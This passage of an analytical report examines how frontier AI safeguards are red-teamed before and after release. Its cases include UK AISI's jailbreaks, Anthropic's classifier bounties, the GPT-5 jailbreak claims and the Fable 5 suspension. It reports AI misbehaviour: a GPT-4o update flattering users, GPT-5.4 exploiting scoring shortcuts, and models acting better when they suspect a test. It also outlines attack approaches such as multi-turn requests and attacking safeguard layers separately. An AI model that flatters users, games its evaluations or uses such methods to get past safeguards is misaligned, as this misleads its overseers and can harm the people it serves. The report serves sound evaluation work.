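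These results are good evidence that the new classifiers were not simply worse. But like GPT-4.5's scores on reused prompts, they don't show how well the system would withstand someone devising new attacks. The 10,000 examples also came from only 25 questions, and Anthropic compared the old and new classifiers on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model than the one it was about to release.

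Besides replaying old attacks, Anthropic had its own teams and outside partners test release candidates. It reports that its bug bounty and other red-teaming uncovered several methods that could extract prohibited information. The answers were usually much less complete than those of a model without safeguards. Anthropic said it had effective remedies for all the vulnerabilities.

Classifiers can change within days. Anthropic needed 30 to 40 minutes to create a new one from reported attacks and another hour or two to evaluate it, although deployment could take days. In one trial, it split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming by date. It had a language model write variations on the earlier prompts, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the later ones. The attackers' success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, which suggests that the new classifier blocked much more than the exact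 prompts it was built from. But on one set of advanced biology questions, the share of harmless requests that the classifier blocked rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Complaints from legitimate users could then lead a company to loosen the classifier again after red-teaming has ended.

When UK AISI tested GPT-5.5, its experts developed a universal jailbreak in six hours. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the version it provided to UK AISI had a configuration fault, so the institute could not verify that the final configuration worked.

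OpenAI's other evidence came from the separate external campaigns. Red-teamers in those campaigns used requests chosen to test the limits of OpenAI's policy, including during long tasks in which the model acted on its own. The launch configuration blocked the verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks they found, and later configurations held up better against jailbreak strategies from earlier rounds. These results are useful evidence about the product the public received, but OpenAI does not state whether any of those red-teamers tried UK AISI's attack, or how long they spent looking for new attacks on the launch configuration.

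New attacks matter because GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity. A slower reasoning model then checks the responses in those conversations and blocks any it judges too dangerous. An update to the second stage won't stop an attack that gets past the first, and a change to the first can let through requests that the second would have blocked.

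But testing the model without its classifiers would also have been misleading. In OpenAI's tests of the biological safeguards, experts who kept trying could get the model itself to produce prohibited answers. The classifier identified the high-priority jailbreaks, and OpenAI reports that the launch configuration blocked the ones the company had verified.

### The product around the model

Some safeguards work only through user accounts. OpenAI, for example, can investigate a user whose requests look dangerous and restrict or ban the account. Red-teamers working with the company's permission may never face these measures. Testing without them makes the product look weaker than it is against an attacker who needs weeks of help, though this matters less if the attacker needs only one answer.

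Many of OpenAI's own tests leave out other protections too. To estimate how often GPT-5.5 would give prohibited answers in ordinary use, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model and had GPT-5.5 write the last reply. It estimated, for instance, that about 0.056% of turns would potentially break its harassment policy. These estimates cover the model alone, and OpenAI expects lower rates in production, where other safeguards apply.

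The same weights can also perform differently under different settings. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 with a setting that uses more parallel computing power. OpenAI generally treats the safety results for one as strong evidence about the other, and tests Pro separately where it thinks the setting could matter. In an article on Astra's benchmark scores, Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI publishes the highest score at any effort setting, which may differ slightly from what most ChatGPT users get. The highest score is the right one to use when testing for dangerous capabilities, since a malicious user can choose the setting. When testing safeguards, the company needs to find the setting at which they are weakest, which might not be the one that produces the highest score.

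Finally, safeguards can stop working. Anthropic plans for periods when its output classifiers are down and the model answers harmful requests. It expects these periods to be rare but considers them somewhat worse than periods when a universal jailbreak is available. Partners that offer its models may also use different safeguards. A pre-release test of a single working configuration can't cover these cases.

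### How small is a small difference?

The argument over checkpoints came up again in April 2025, when a former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was "bad practice" to release a model other than the one evaluated. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) quotes both remarks.

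The critic's rule that testers should see the exact version the public gets is almost impossible to follow literally. If a developer fixes what the testers find, it releases a different system from the one they tested. It could ask them to test again, but any further fix would change the system again, so the process would end only when a round of testing found nothing worth fixing. Waiting for the final version can also leave less time for testing, and an evaluator may learn more from three weeks with a nearly finished model than from three days with the final one.

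Testing an earlier checkpoint is easiest to defend for capabilities, because developers can leave a safety margin. If the checkpoint falls far short of a dangerous threshold, a slightly more capable release probably will too. Leaving a margin for safeguards is much harder, because one new universal jailbreak can undo them. Anthropic's rule for repeating its full safety evaluations, described in its *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, depends on whether a changed model is "notably more capable". That is a sensible test of whether the model has become more dangerous, but a model can become easier to jailbreak without gaining any capability.

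A claim that the tested and released versions are nearly identical needs more support than the developer's word. The easiest evidence to provide is an exact record of what changed: whether the weights are the same, which system prompt and classifiers each version had, and what further training was done. If nothing changed, the old results apply. Terms like "near-final" and "representative" don't give outsiders enough information to judge.

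If something did change, the developer can run the same tests on both versions. This may take many attempts, because the most important failures may be rare. Suppose an attack works 1% of the time on the tested version and 2% of the time on the release. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, testers would need about 2,300 attempts on each version. With a few dozen attempts, they would probably miss it.

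The developer also needs to report failures by category, since an average can hide a large change in one area. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 illustrate this, although these are successive models, not two checkpoints of one model. On a set of difficult cyber conversations drawn from real use, the share of responses that complied with policy fell from 96.4% to 92.8%, so the share that broke it doubled, from 3.6% to 7.2%. On a second set, of synthetic conversations, GPT-5.5 did very slightly better than GPT-5.4.

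Even a careful comparison like this measures only attacks that somebody has already written. Skilled people have to attack the release configuration afresh, and adapt to what they see, to find out whether a change has created a new weakness. For GPT-5.5, that would have meant giving UK AISI's experts a working copy of the launch configuration and seeing whether they needed another six hours to break it or much longer.

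## What are testers asked to look for, and what may they see?

A team with plenty of time and a working copy of the launch configuration can still miss a serious weakness if its task brief doesn't cover it. The brief specifies which requests are prohibited, how answers are graded and what subject the team may test. The team's access determines how much of the system it can see while it works.

### How the brief limits what testers find

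Most or all of the roughly 5,000 hours of red-teaming that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 may have gone into testing biological safeguards. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions more than 5,000 hours of testing, over three campaigns, as part of the stress-testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards. It refers readers to the system cards of both GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, so the two products may have shared the hours. This figure and the one reported for GPT-5 probably describe the same campaigns. If so, the testers spent those hours on biological safeguards rather than on explosives, which outsiders asked about within a day of the release.

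Some techniques, such as spreading a request over many turns, would probably have worked on both subjects because they do not depend on biology. But a monitor trained to recognise biological misuse cannot be expected to stop a question about explosives.

The brief also defines misuse. UK AISI tested both products for biological misuse as OpenAI's policies define it. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI also supplied the test requests. This saves time because nobody has to argue about whether an answer was prohibited, and staff can act on the results at once. But testers who take their requests from the company are unlikely to discover harmful requests that its list omits.

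Someone must then decide how much help an answer must give to count as a failure. In tests of ChatGPT Agent, 16 researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, and 16 of the attacks exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds, according to VentureBeat. Some of the other 94 may have drawn out useful information, but not enough to exceed the thresholds.

Grading rules can change a capability result just as much. GPT-5.4's successes in METR's tests at first suggested a time horizon of about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that the model had achieved some of them by exploiting shortcuts in the tasks or the scoring. Excluding those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours, according to OpenAI's advice to evaluators.

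METR evaluated GPT-5 before release to determine whether it, or a model soon to follow, could pose a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes two advances in method. First, an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose and also exposed many cases of cheating. Second, OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist", and its answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI also attested that its internal results did not contradict METR's findings.

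These checks made METR's assessment of what GPT-5 might do by itself more reliable. But even a perfect evaluation of loss of control would not show whether a stranger could get the model to explain how to build a bomb.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

A brief can also miss failures other than jailbreaks. OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday 27 April, the company could see from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began returning ChatGPT to the previous version, which took about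 24 hours.

OpenAI reviewed such updates with automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. It also ran safety evaluations, mostly for direct harm by malicious users but also for answers on subjects such as suicide and health. Its own experts tried each model by hand in what staff called "vibe checks". Finally, a small number of users got the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product.

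None of the evaluations that an update had to pass measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. Its researchers were also studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

Some of the expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they worried more about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI weighed their unease against good results from the automated evaluations and the A/B test. It launched the update and a week later called this the wrong decision.

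The A/B test was particularly unlikely to catch this fault because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the model's training signals. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have combined to cause the problem. The company believes these changes weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the user ratings probably added to the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. A model that has learned to win approval will tend to get good ratings from test users too, so running the test for longer or on many more users would probably have produced the same misleading result.

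OpenAI describes red-teaming as a step for frontier models and risky new products, so an ordinary update like this one may not have been red-teamed. A dedicated sycophancy test would probably have caught the fault, and OpenAI said it was adding one. It also promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the only evidence is testers' impressions.

The second promise may be more useful, because a company can only write tests for failures it has already thought of. Testers who are free to explore can find others. For example, they found that GPT-4o's speech mode sometimes imitated a user's voice. But their discoveries won't help if the people who decide on the release ignore them.

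### Levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for outside evaluators. Each combines access to the model, information about it and time.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Inputs and outputs, checkpoints, a helpful-only model, the chain of thought, and the option to switch classifiers off | System prompt, topics in the training data, a list of safeguards and figures on how well the filters work | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
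| AL2 (grey-box) | Also fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible outputs, and the classifiers' responses | Also the company's evaluation methods in detail and the settings under which the model runs | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 (white-box) | Also activations, gradients and full access to the classifiers | Also the make-up of the training data, full internal test reports and the filters' thresholds | More than 20 business days | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

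Gradients measure how a small change in the input or the weights would alter the output, which lets testers search for attacks systematically. As of January 2026, outside evaluators did not appear to have tried full white-box access on any closed model. Even AL1 gives testers more access than its label suggests, since ordinary customers can't switch off a classifier or use a helpful-only model. METR had 7 days with GPT-4.5 and 15 days with o3 and o4-mini, and both periods would be too short to meet AL1.

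Deeper access can make up for some lost time, though extra documents help little if testers have no time to read them. Suppose a model would give one particular prohibited answer once in 1,000 attempts. A tester who sees only outputs needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. A tester who can see the probability of each successive piece of text can calculate how likely the answer is without waiting for it to appear. This works only for an answer the tester has already written down, and a long harmful answer could take countless forms.

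Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators who see output probabilities may work out details of a model's design, including its size. A team that studies classifiers learns how to get past them, and its notes would help attackers if they leaked. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies might accidentally pass one company's methods to another. Protecting against these risks takes staff time, and the few people with the right experience may be busy.

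*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) describes several ways to reduce the risk of leaks. Evaluators could run their tests through an interface that never releases the weights. They could also develop tests on a mock version of the model for the company to run on the real one. Another option is to work on the company's premises, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. The paper adds that the company's own employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

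Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, also prefer on-site testing but think it isn't feasible yet. They warn that remote evaluation exposes a model to theft and manipulation, including by states. This disagreement affects how soon companies could offer white-box access, though much of AL2 needs no new technology. OpenAI has already let outsiders fine-tune models and see output probabilities.

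### What black-box testers cannot tell

When a request fails, a black-box tester often can't tell why. The model may have refused, a filter may have stopped the request before it reached the model, or a second filter may have blocked an answer the model had already begun to write. The difference matters because, in the last case, anyone who gets past the second filter gets the answer. Casper and colleagues say one of the main faults of black-box audits is that testers can't study such components separately.

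They also argue that queries alone can prove that a failure exists but not that none does. The tester chooses which inputs to try, and those choices bias the result. With access to gradients, a tester can instead calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model towards a prohibited answer. This is harder with text than with images, because a word can't change by a tiny amount, but researchers have found workable approximations. The resulting prompts can look like gibberish, and a person would be very unlikely to think of them.

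Casper and colleagues acknowledge that some black-box methods are competitive with white-box attacks against language models, and that some of the most effective attacks involve people writing prompts or guiding the search for them. They argue that testers who can use both kinds of method will find failures that testers limited to one would miss.

Deeper access might also help with a fault like GPT-4o's flattery. Casper and colleagues imagine an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples and look for pandering, but an auditor who can see the model's internal representations can train a simple classifier to read a user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics, which is stronger evidence against pandering than a set of reassuring answers. If it succeeds,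 the auditor still has to find out whether the model uses the information. Casper and colleagues concede that such techniques are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly.

A newer argument for deeper access is that models increasingly recognise tests and may behave better in them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites an experiment that Apollo ran with OpenAI on o3, which required the ability to edit the model's reasoning. When the researchers removed passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

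Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough either. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview wrote that it suspected a test at a rate of 0.8%, while its internal states showed signs of unwritten suspicion at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo has an interest in wider access because it runs evaluations of this kind, but the measurements support its view that outputs can mislead. They are less relevant to jailbreaks, because safeguard testers want to know what a hostile user can get out of a model, whereas Apollo wants to know how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking. A model that suspects a test might also refuse harmful requests more readily, but the o3 experiment did not measure that.

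### When testers see more than attackers

Companies have sometimes given testers much more than black-box access. In May 2025, UK AISI began attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and it continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models and its internal policy guidance. The testers could read the safety monitors' chain of thought. OpenAI also disabled the system that bans accounts and switched off selected protections so that the institute could attack others separately.

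Testers can need far fewer attempts if they are able to switch off safeguard layers and attack them one at a time. If two layers each let through 1 attempt in 100, independently of each other, a tester who attacks both at once succeeds about once in 10,000 attempts and learns little from the failures. A tester who can attack each layer alone needs about 100 attempts per layer, and can then try to combine the two methods. If testers can also read why the monitor flagged an attempt, they have a better idea of what to change next.

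The two teams met roughly once a week. UK AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and UK AISI attacked again. UK AISI's reports led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, correct its policy enforcement and train some classifiers further. Because UK AISI tested the whole product, it also found faults outside the model, where some configurations let malicious content in or out without triggering moderation. VentureBeat reports that red teams exposed seven universal exploits in ChatGPT Agent, and describes UK AISI's access to the agent's reasoning as unprecedented.

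OpenAI points out that real attackers don't have these advantages and would find some of the failures much harder to discover. It also reports UK AISI's view that the safeguards became substantially stronger. Towards the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack on the full system, and it set off many moderation flags in the process. A real attacker would probably have lost the account before finishing. This is a good reason to worry less about one person with one account, but it is less reassuring about many people who each set off a few flags and share what they learn.

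All of this work concerned biology, so UK AISI had no reason under its brief to try a request about explosives, however much it could see of the biological monitors.

US CAISI's early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its team understand how the system was built, but the team later attacked the released version. It found two vulnerabilities and at first thought they were useless to an attacker, because the product's security measures seemed to block them. Further analysis led the team to a combined attack that worked about half the time. If the team had been asked to list exploitable flaws by a fixed date, it might have stopped at its first judgement.

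### Request limits, confidentiality and publication

Evaluators who must wait for the public product are subject to its limits on the number of requests. Charnock and colleagues warn that these limits may leave evaluators with too few results to be statistically significant. The limits set for testers before release are harder to find out. In its 2026 advice, OpenAI recommends that reports state the number of attempts, the amount of text the model processed, the time taken and the cost. Readers could then tell an attack that failed 50 times from one that failed 50,000 times.

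OpenAI also decides how much outsiders see. By default, it gives assessors models and information it intends for the public or considers ready for production, and it provides more when an evaluation requires it. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, sometimes in credits for its models, and says payment never depends on the results.

OpenAI's sample contract terms treat the outputs of unreleased models, including individual snapshots, as confidential. The same applies to anything a tester creates or discovers by using those models. A tester who finds a jailbreak on an early checkpoint may therefore need OpenAI's written permission to publish it, even after the finished model is released. One published excerpt ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. OpenAI has approved reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular for publication.

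Under these terms, testers can still find a weakness and report it to OpenAI. But the terms can prevent other researchers from trying the attack on a different model, and they make it harder for the public to compare a tester's account with the company's. Some unflattering results become public, including UK AISI's universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, though readers can't know how many others remain private.

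### Which limits hide weaknesses, and which hide causes?

People who jailbreak a closed model after release can't see its weights or activations. At most, they can develop an attack on an open model and try it on the closed one, as researchers did with GPT-4 and Claude 2. Black-box testers could in principle have found the same weaknesses, so lack of white-box access can't fully explain why they missed them. It may have slowed them down, though, which matters more when they have only a few days.

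A narrow brief can hide a weakness completely, because deeper access and extra weeks won't show how the system responds to a kind of request that nobody tries. Poor grading has much the same effect, since testers may see a failure that nobody counts, as happened with GPT-4o. Limits on requests, by contrast, mainly hide rare failures.

With black-box access, testers mostly miss the causes of a model's problems, but in two important cases they could miss the problem itself. The model may contain a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave, or it may behave well only because it recognises a test. In either case, its outputs could look fine throughout the testing period.

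Outside testers who see only a system's outputs can't easily check whether the developer has found the fault behind an attack they reported. The developer can investigate the attack with full access to its own system. Suppose a filter fails because it reads only the beginning of a long message. Testers who know this can try many other long messages after the repair, while those who know only that one prompt worked can retry it and guess at variations. If the developer has blocked only that prompt, users may find a variation that still works.

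## What did outsiders find after release, and how quickly?

Public claims that someone has broken a new model are common, but few include the details needed to judge them: how long after release the attack came, how much work it took, how harmful the answers were, and whether the developer acknowledges it. Headlines usually include only the time since release, which is a poor guide to effort because many people can attack a popular model on the same day. If 10,000 users each spent half an hour attacking GPT-5 on its first day, their total would equal the 5,000 hours of red-teaming that OpenAI reported for it.

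The fullest public record comes from Anthropic, which had two groups of people attack similar safeguards, one by invitation and one open to anybody.

### Constitutional Classifiers: a private bounty and a public demonstration

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two classifiers that guard a Claude model. One checks what the user sends, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model generated from a list, called a constitution, of permitted and forbidden content.

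Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants to the private test. About 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Participants had two months to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if it scored at least half as well for relevant detail as a typical answer from a helpful-only model. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for each jailbreak report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered, and paid $95,000 in total.

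None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the graders required as much detail as the helpful-only model gave, no report answered more than five. The most successful participant reached six by combining several reports.

Anthropic usually gives the effort as more than 3,000 hours, the low end of its estimate. The central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Sharma and colleagues calculated it from usage logs and calibrated it against participants' self-reported hours, so they warn that it may be too high.

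The system that withstood these attacks refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, so Anthropic could not have sold it. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak until staff traced it to a software error that let the system send up to 128 more tokens (words or parts of words) after the output classifier flagged an answer. Anthropic did not count this as a defeat for the classifiers, which had worked, but a real attacker would still have received the text.

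Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because he thought an attack that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. The case for Anthropic's criterion is that making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice needs help with nearly all of them. In a simplified model, Sharma and colleagues assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, so the chance of getting detailed answers for ten steps in a row is about 0.6%.

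That calculation treats the steps as independent and equally hard. An attacker who already knows most of the process may need only one answer, and attackers can pool their methods. Four reports answered even the most resistant question, so the participants as a group got answers to all ten questions that met the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues believe that the best reports mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading, so these answers may have been less useful than their scores suggest.

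The public demonstration ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it, in more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak. It considered another participant's result borderline, because the attacker had to supply parts of one answer and rework the attack for some of the other questions.

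| | Private bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| System | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Probably a later version that added 0.38 percentage points to refusals |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| People | 183 active, chosen from applicants | 339, open to anyone |
| Duration | Two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (3,242 to 7,417) | About 3,700 hours |
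| Reward | Up to $15,000 per report, scaled by questions answered | Nothing at first; from the third day, $10,000 for the first to pass all eight and $20,000 for the first universal jailbreak |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | An automated grader that participants could use repeatedly |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus one borderline |

The evidence is mixed on whether the change of version made the attackers' task easier. The prototype refused nearly half of all requests, which left attackers little to work with. But in Anthropic's automated tests, when Sharma and colleagues applied the later method to the bounty's topic, the resulting classifiers stopped more of the bounty's attacks than the prototype had, while refusing only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. They cautioned that nobody had designed those attacks with the newer system in mind.

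The people and the incentives changed too. An open contest can attract someone who would never have applied for an invitation, and a prize for the first universal jailbreak rewards a different kind of work from a payment for each extra question. Participants in the demonstration could also learn from the grader much faster. Anthropic ran each test once and changed almost everything between them, so we can't tell which change mattered. To find out, it would have needed to have the same people attack both versions, or both groups attack the same version, with the same questions and rewards.

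Chance alone could explain the whole difference. If attackers in both tests found universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of about one every 3,700 hours, the private group would have had about a 28% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours. Counting the borderline case doubles the rate and lowers that chance to about 8%.

Anthropic says the demonstration was easier than a real attack in some ways. A criminal has no grader to confirm that an answer is correct and would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the whole week. In a product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering them and trained a replacement. UK AISI later reported what it believes was the first automated attack to succeed against these classifiers.

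### The GPT-5 claims of August 2025

Three security companies, NeuralTrust, Tenable and SPLX, claimed to have jailbroken GPT-5 within a day of its release. All three stood to gain from the publicity. SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI’s new safety-training method* reports that NeuralTrust obtained instructions for a Molotov cocktail after three messages and Tenable obtained a detailed recipe for one after four. Tenable (2025) described this as building an explosive, but a Molotov cocktail is a bottle of burning fuel. The answers are evidence that the model's refusals failed, but they gave an attacker very little help, because nobody needs a frontier model to learn how to make a Molotov cocktail.

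The 24 hours cover only the time the companies had with GPT-5 and leave out the work of developing their methods. *GPT-5 Hacked in 24 Hours. Experts Find Surprising Weaknesses* (Red Hot Cyber, 2025) reports that NeuralTrust used a proprietary technique and that the same researchers had broken xAI's Grok 4 in two days. Tenable used a technique close to one that already had a name. The message counts also leave out the failed attempts that came before the successful conversations.

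SPLX ran a broader test, with more than 1,000 attack scenarios. GPT-5 scored lowest without a safety system prompt, with 2.4% for security, 13.6% for safety and 1.7% for business alignment, which roughly means sticking to a company's purposes. With a basic safety prompt, the scores rose to 43.4%, 57.1% and 43%. The lower scores reflect what a business would get if it built on the API without adding safety instructions. They don't describe ChatGPT well, because OpenAI supplies a system prompt there. SC Media does not report which system prompt was used in NeuralTrust's and Tenable's tests.

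GPT-5 did badly on SPLX's tests even with a hardened prompt, scoring 55% compared with 97% for the older GPT-4o, according to United Nations University's *Findings from SPLX and NeuralTrust testing following the August 2025 GPT-5 release*. The paper suggests that better reasoning can widen the gap between what a model can do and how well its developer controls it, but two models are not enough to support that. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, compared capability scores with jailbreak resistance across models and found an R² of 0.097, so differences in capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. In OpenAI's own tests on an academic jailbreak benchmark, GPT-5 did about as well as GPT-4o. SPLX chose its own scenarios and scoring, so its results may reflect weaknesses that the benchmark doesn't measure, or stricter scoring.

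OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the jailbreaks, but a spokesperson told SC Media that the company was continually improving its safeguards. There is no public record of whether earlier testers had obtained similar answers.

### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's system card, they are two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards for subjects such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has some of those safeguards lifted and went to a small number of trusted partners. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead.

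Three days later, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the US government had imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred foreign nationals from using the models, and Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored access the next day. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, also traces the controls to Amazon's researchers.

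A weakness found after release led to the suspension, but it may not have been serious. The Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the vulnerabilities it had seen were minor and already known. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, many less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

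If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't already get elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to reach that conclusion, but it named the models involved, and anyone with Amazon's report can repeat the tests. Anthropic also says that US CAISI tested the safeguards before and after the repair and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The government's reasoning is harder to assess because, according to Anthropic, the letter it received from the government contained no details of the concern.

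Whether the bypass was a failure depends partly on what the classifiers were supposed to block. After the relaunch, Anthropic published a list that classes finding vulnerabilities other models can already find as low-risk, and developing exploits as high-risk. The classifiers are meant to stop high-risk activities, but they also block many low-risk ones as a precaution. By that list, most of what the Amazon researchers obtained was not high-risk, but the exploit code seems to have been. Neither Amazon nor the government could have consulted the list in June, before it was published.

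At the same time, Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of such jailbreaks, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Its assessors score how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the method works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily they could learn of it. They rate a jailbreak CJS-0 if it gives the attacker nothing beyond what existing tools provide, regardless of the other factors. As Anthropic describes it, the Amazon bypass would be CJS-0. One drawback is that the same output can be rated less severe as rival models improve, even though the safeguard has failed in the same way.

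Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The figure doesn't cover variations on that technique. Red Hot Cyber's *Fable 5 Hacked Again After 48 Hours* (2026) reports security researcher Vitto Rivabella's claim that he jailbroke the model again two days after its return. The claim rests on a thread on X, and Anthropic has not confirmed it.

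### Other attacks on Fable 5

A well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator had also claimed success shortly after the launch. He posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that Anthropic disputed the claim. It said that Fable 5 had not written some of the answers and that the rest contained general information already in public sources. In its view, he had bypassed the model's trained refusals, which has long been possible with nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the classifiers that guard against the most serious misuse.

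0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, tried jailbreaks it already knew about on Fable 5, and 11 worked on the model's first day (Hall, 2026, *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*). The comparable counts were 91 for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, so most of the old attacks had stopped working. Hall, who writes for 0DIN, treats 11 as a minimum because the suspension cut the testing short. The counts come from 0DIN alone and don't measure how harmful the answers were.

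Anthropic reported at launch that one of its external partners had tried 30 public jailbreak techniques on harmful cyber requests, using a single message each time, and that Fable 5 complied with none. This result and 0DIN's can both be right. 0DIN may have asked about other subjects or used longer conversations, and some of its jailbreaks may never have been public.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested four families of automated attack on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The software made hundreds of thousands of attempts, and three other models voted on whether each apparent success was real. The laboratory's summary, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), reports that both models resisted most attacks. Disguises fixed in advance almost never worked, and most successes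 came from software that adapted each new attempt to the model's last reply. Replaying old prompts before release would miss this kind of attack. The study appeared a week after the launch, and the public could use Fable 5 for only the first three days of that week.

Testers had also made progress in breaking Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Anthropic says that government bodies, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards in the preceding weeks. An external bug bounty of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic disclosed at launch that UK AISI had "made progress towards one within a brief initial testing window". The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a think tank, reports from the system card that UK AISI had a jailbreak for single-turn conversations within hours, and within days had extended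 it to longer tasks in which the model acts by itself.

Three days after launch, Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak. This is consistent with CNAS's account only if UK AISI's attack worked on too few kinds of request to count as universal. Either way, Anthropic released the model knowing that skilled attackers were making progress. It argued that preventing every universal jailbreak is probably impossible, but that it could make the remaining ones slow and expensive enough to catch. More days with the model might have shown whether UK AISI could develop its attack into a universal jailbreak. This is one of the few cases where a short testing window clearly limited an attack on safeguards rather than a capability evaluation.

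### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. It went to vetted organisations first (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*), so few outsiders could attack it at the start. Press coverage in the following month doesn't seem to include a confirmed public jailbreak. Because so few people could attempt one at launch, the absence of one is weak evidence that the safeguards were stronger than those of earlier models.

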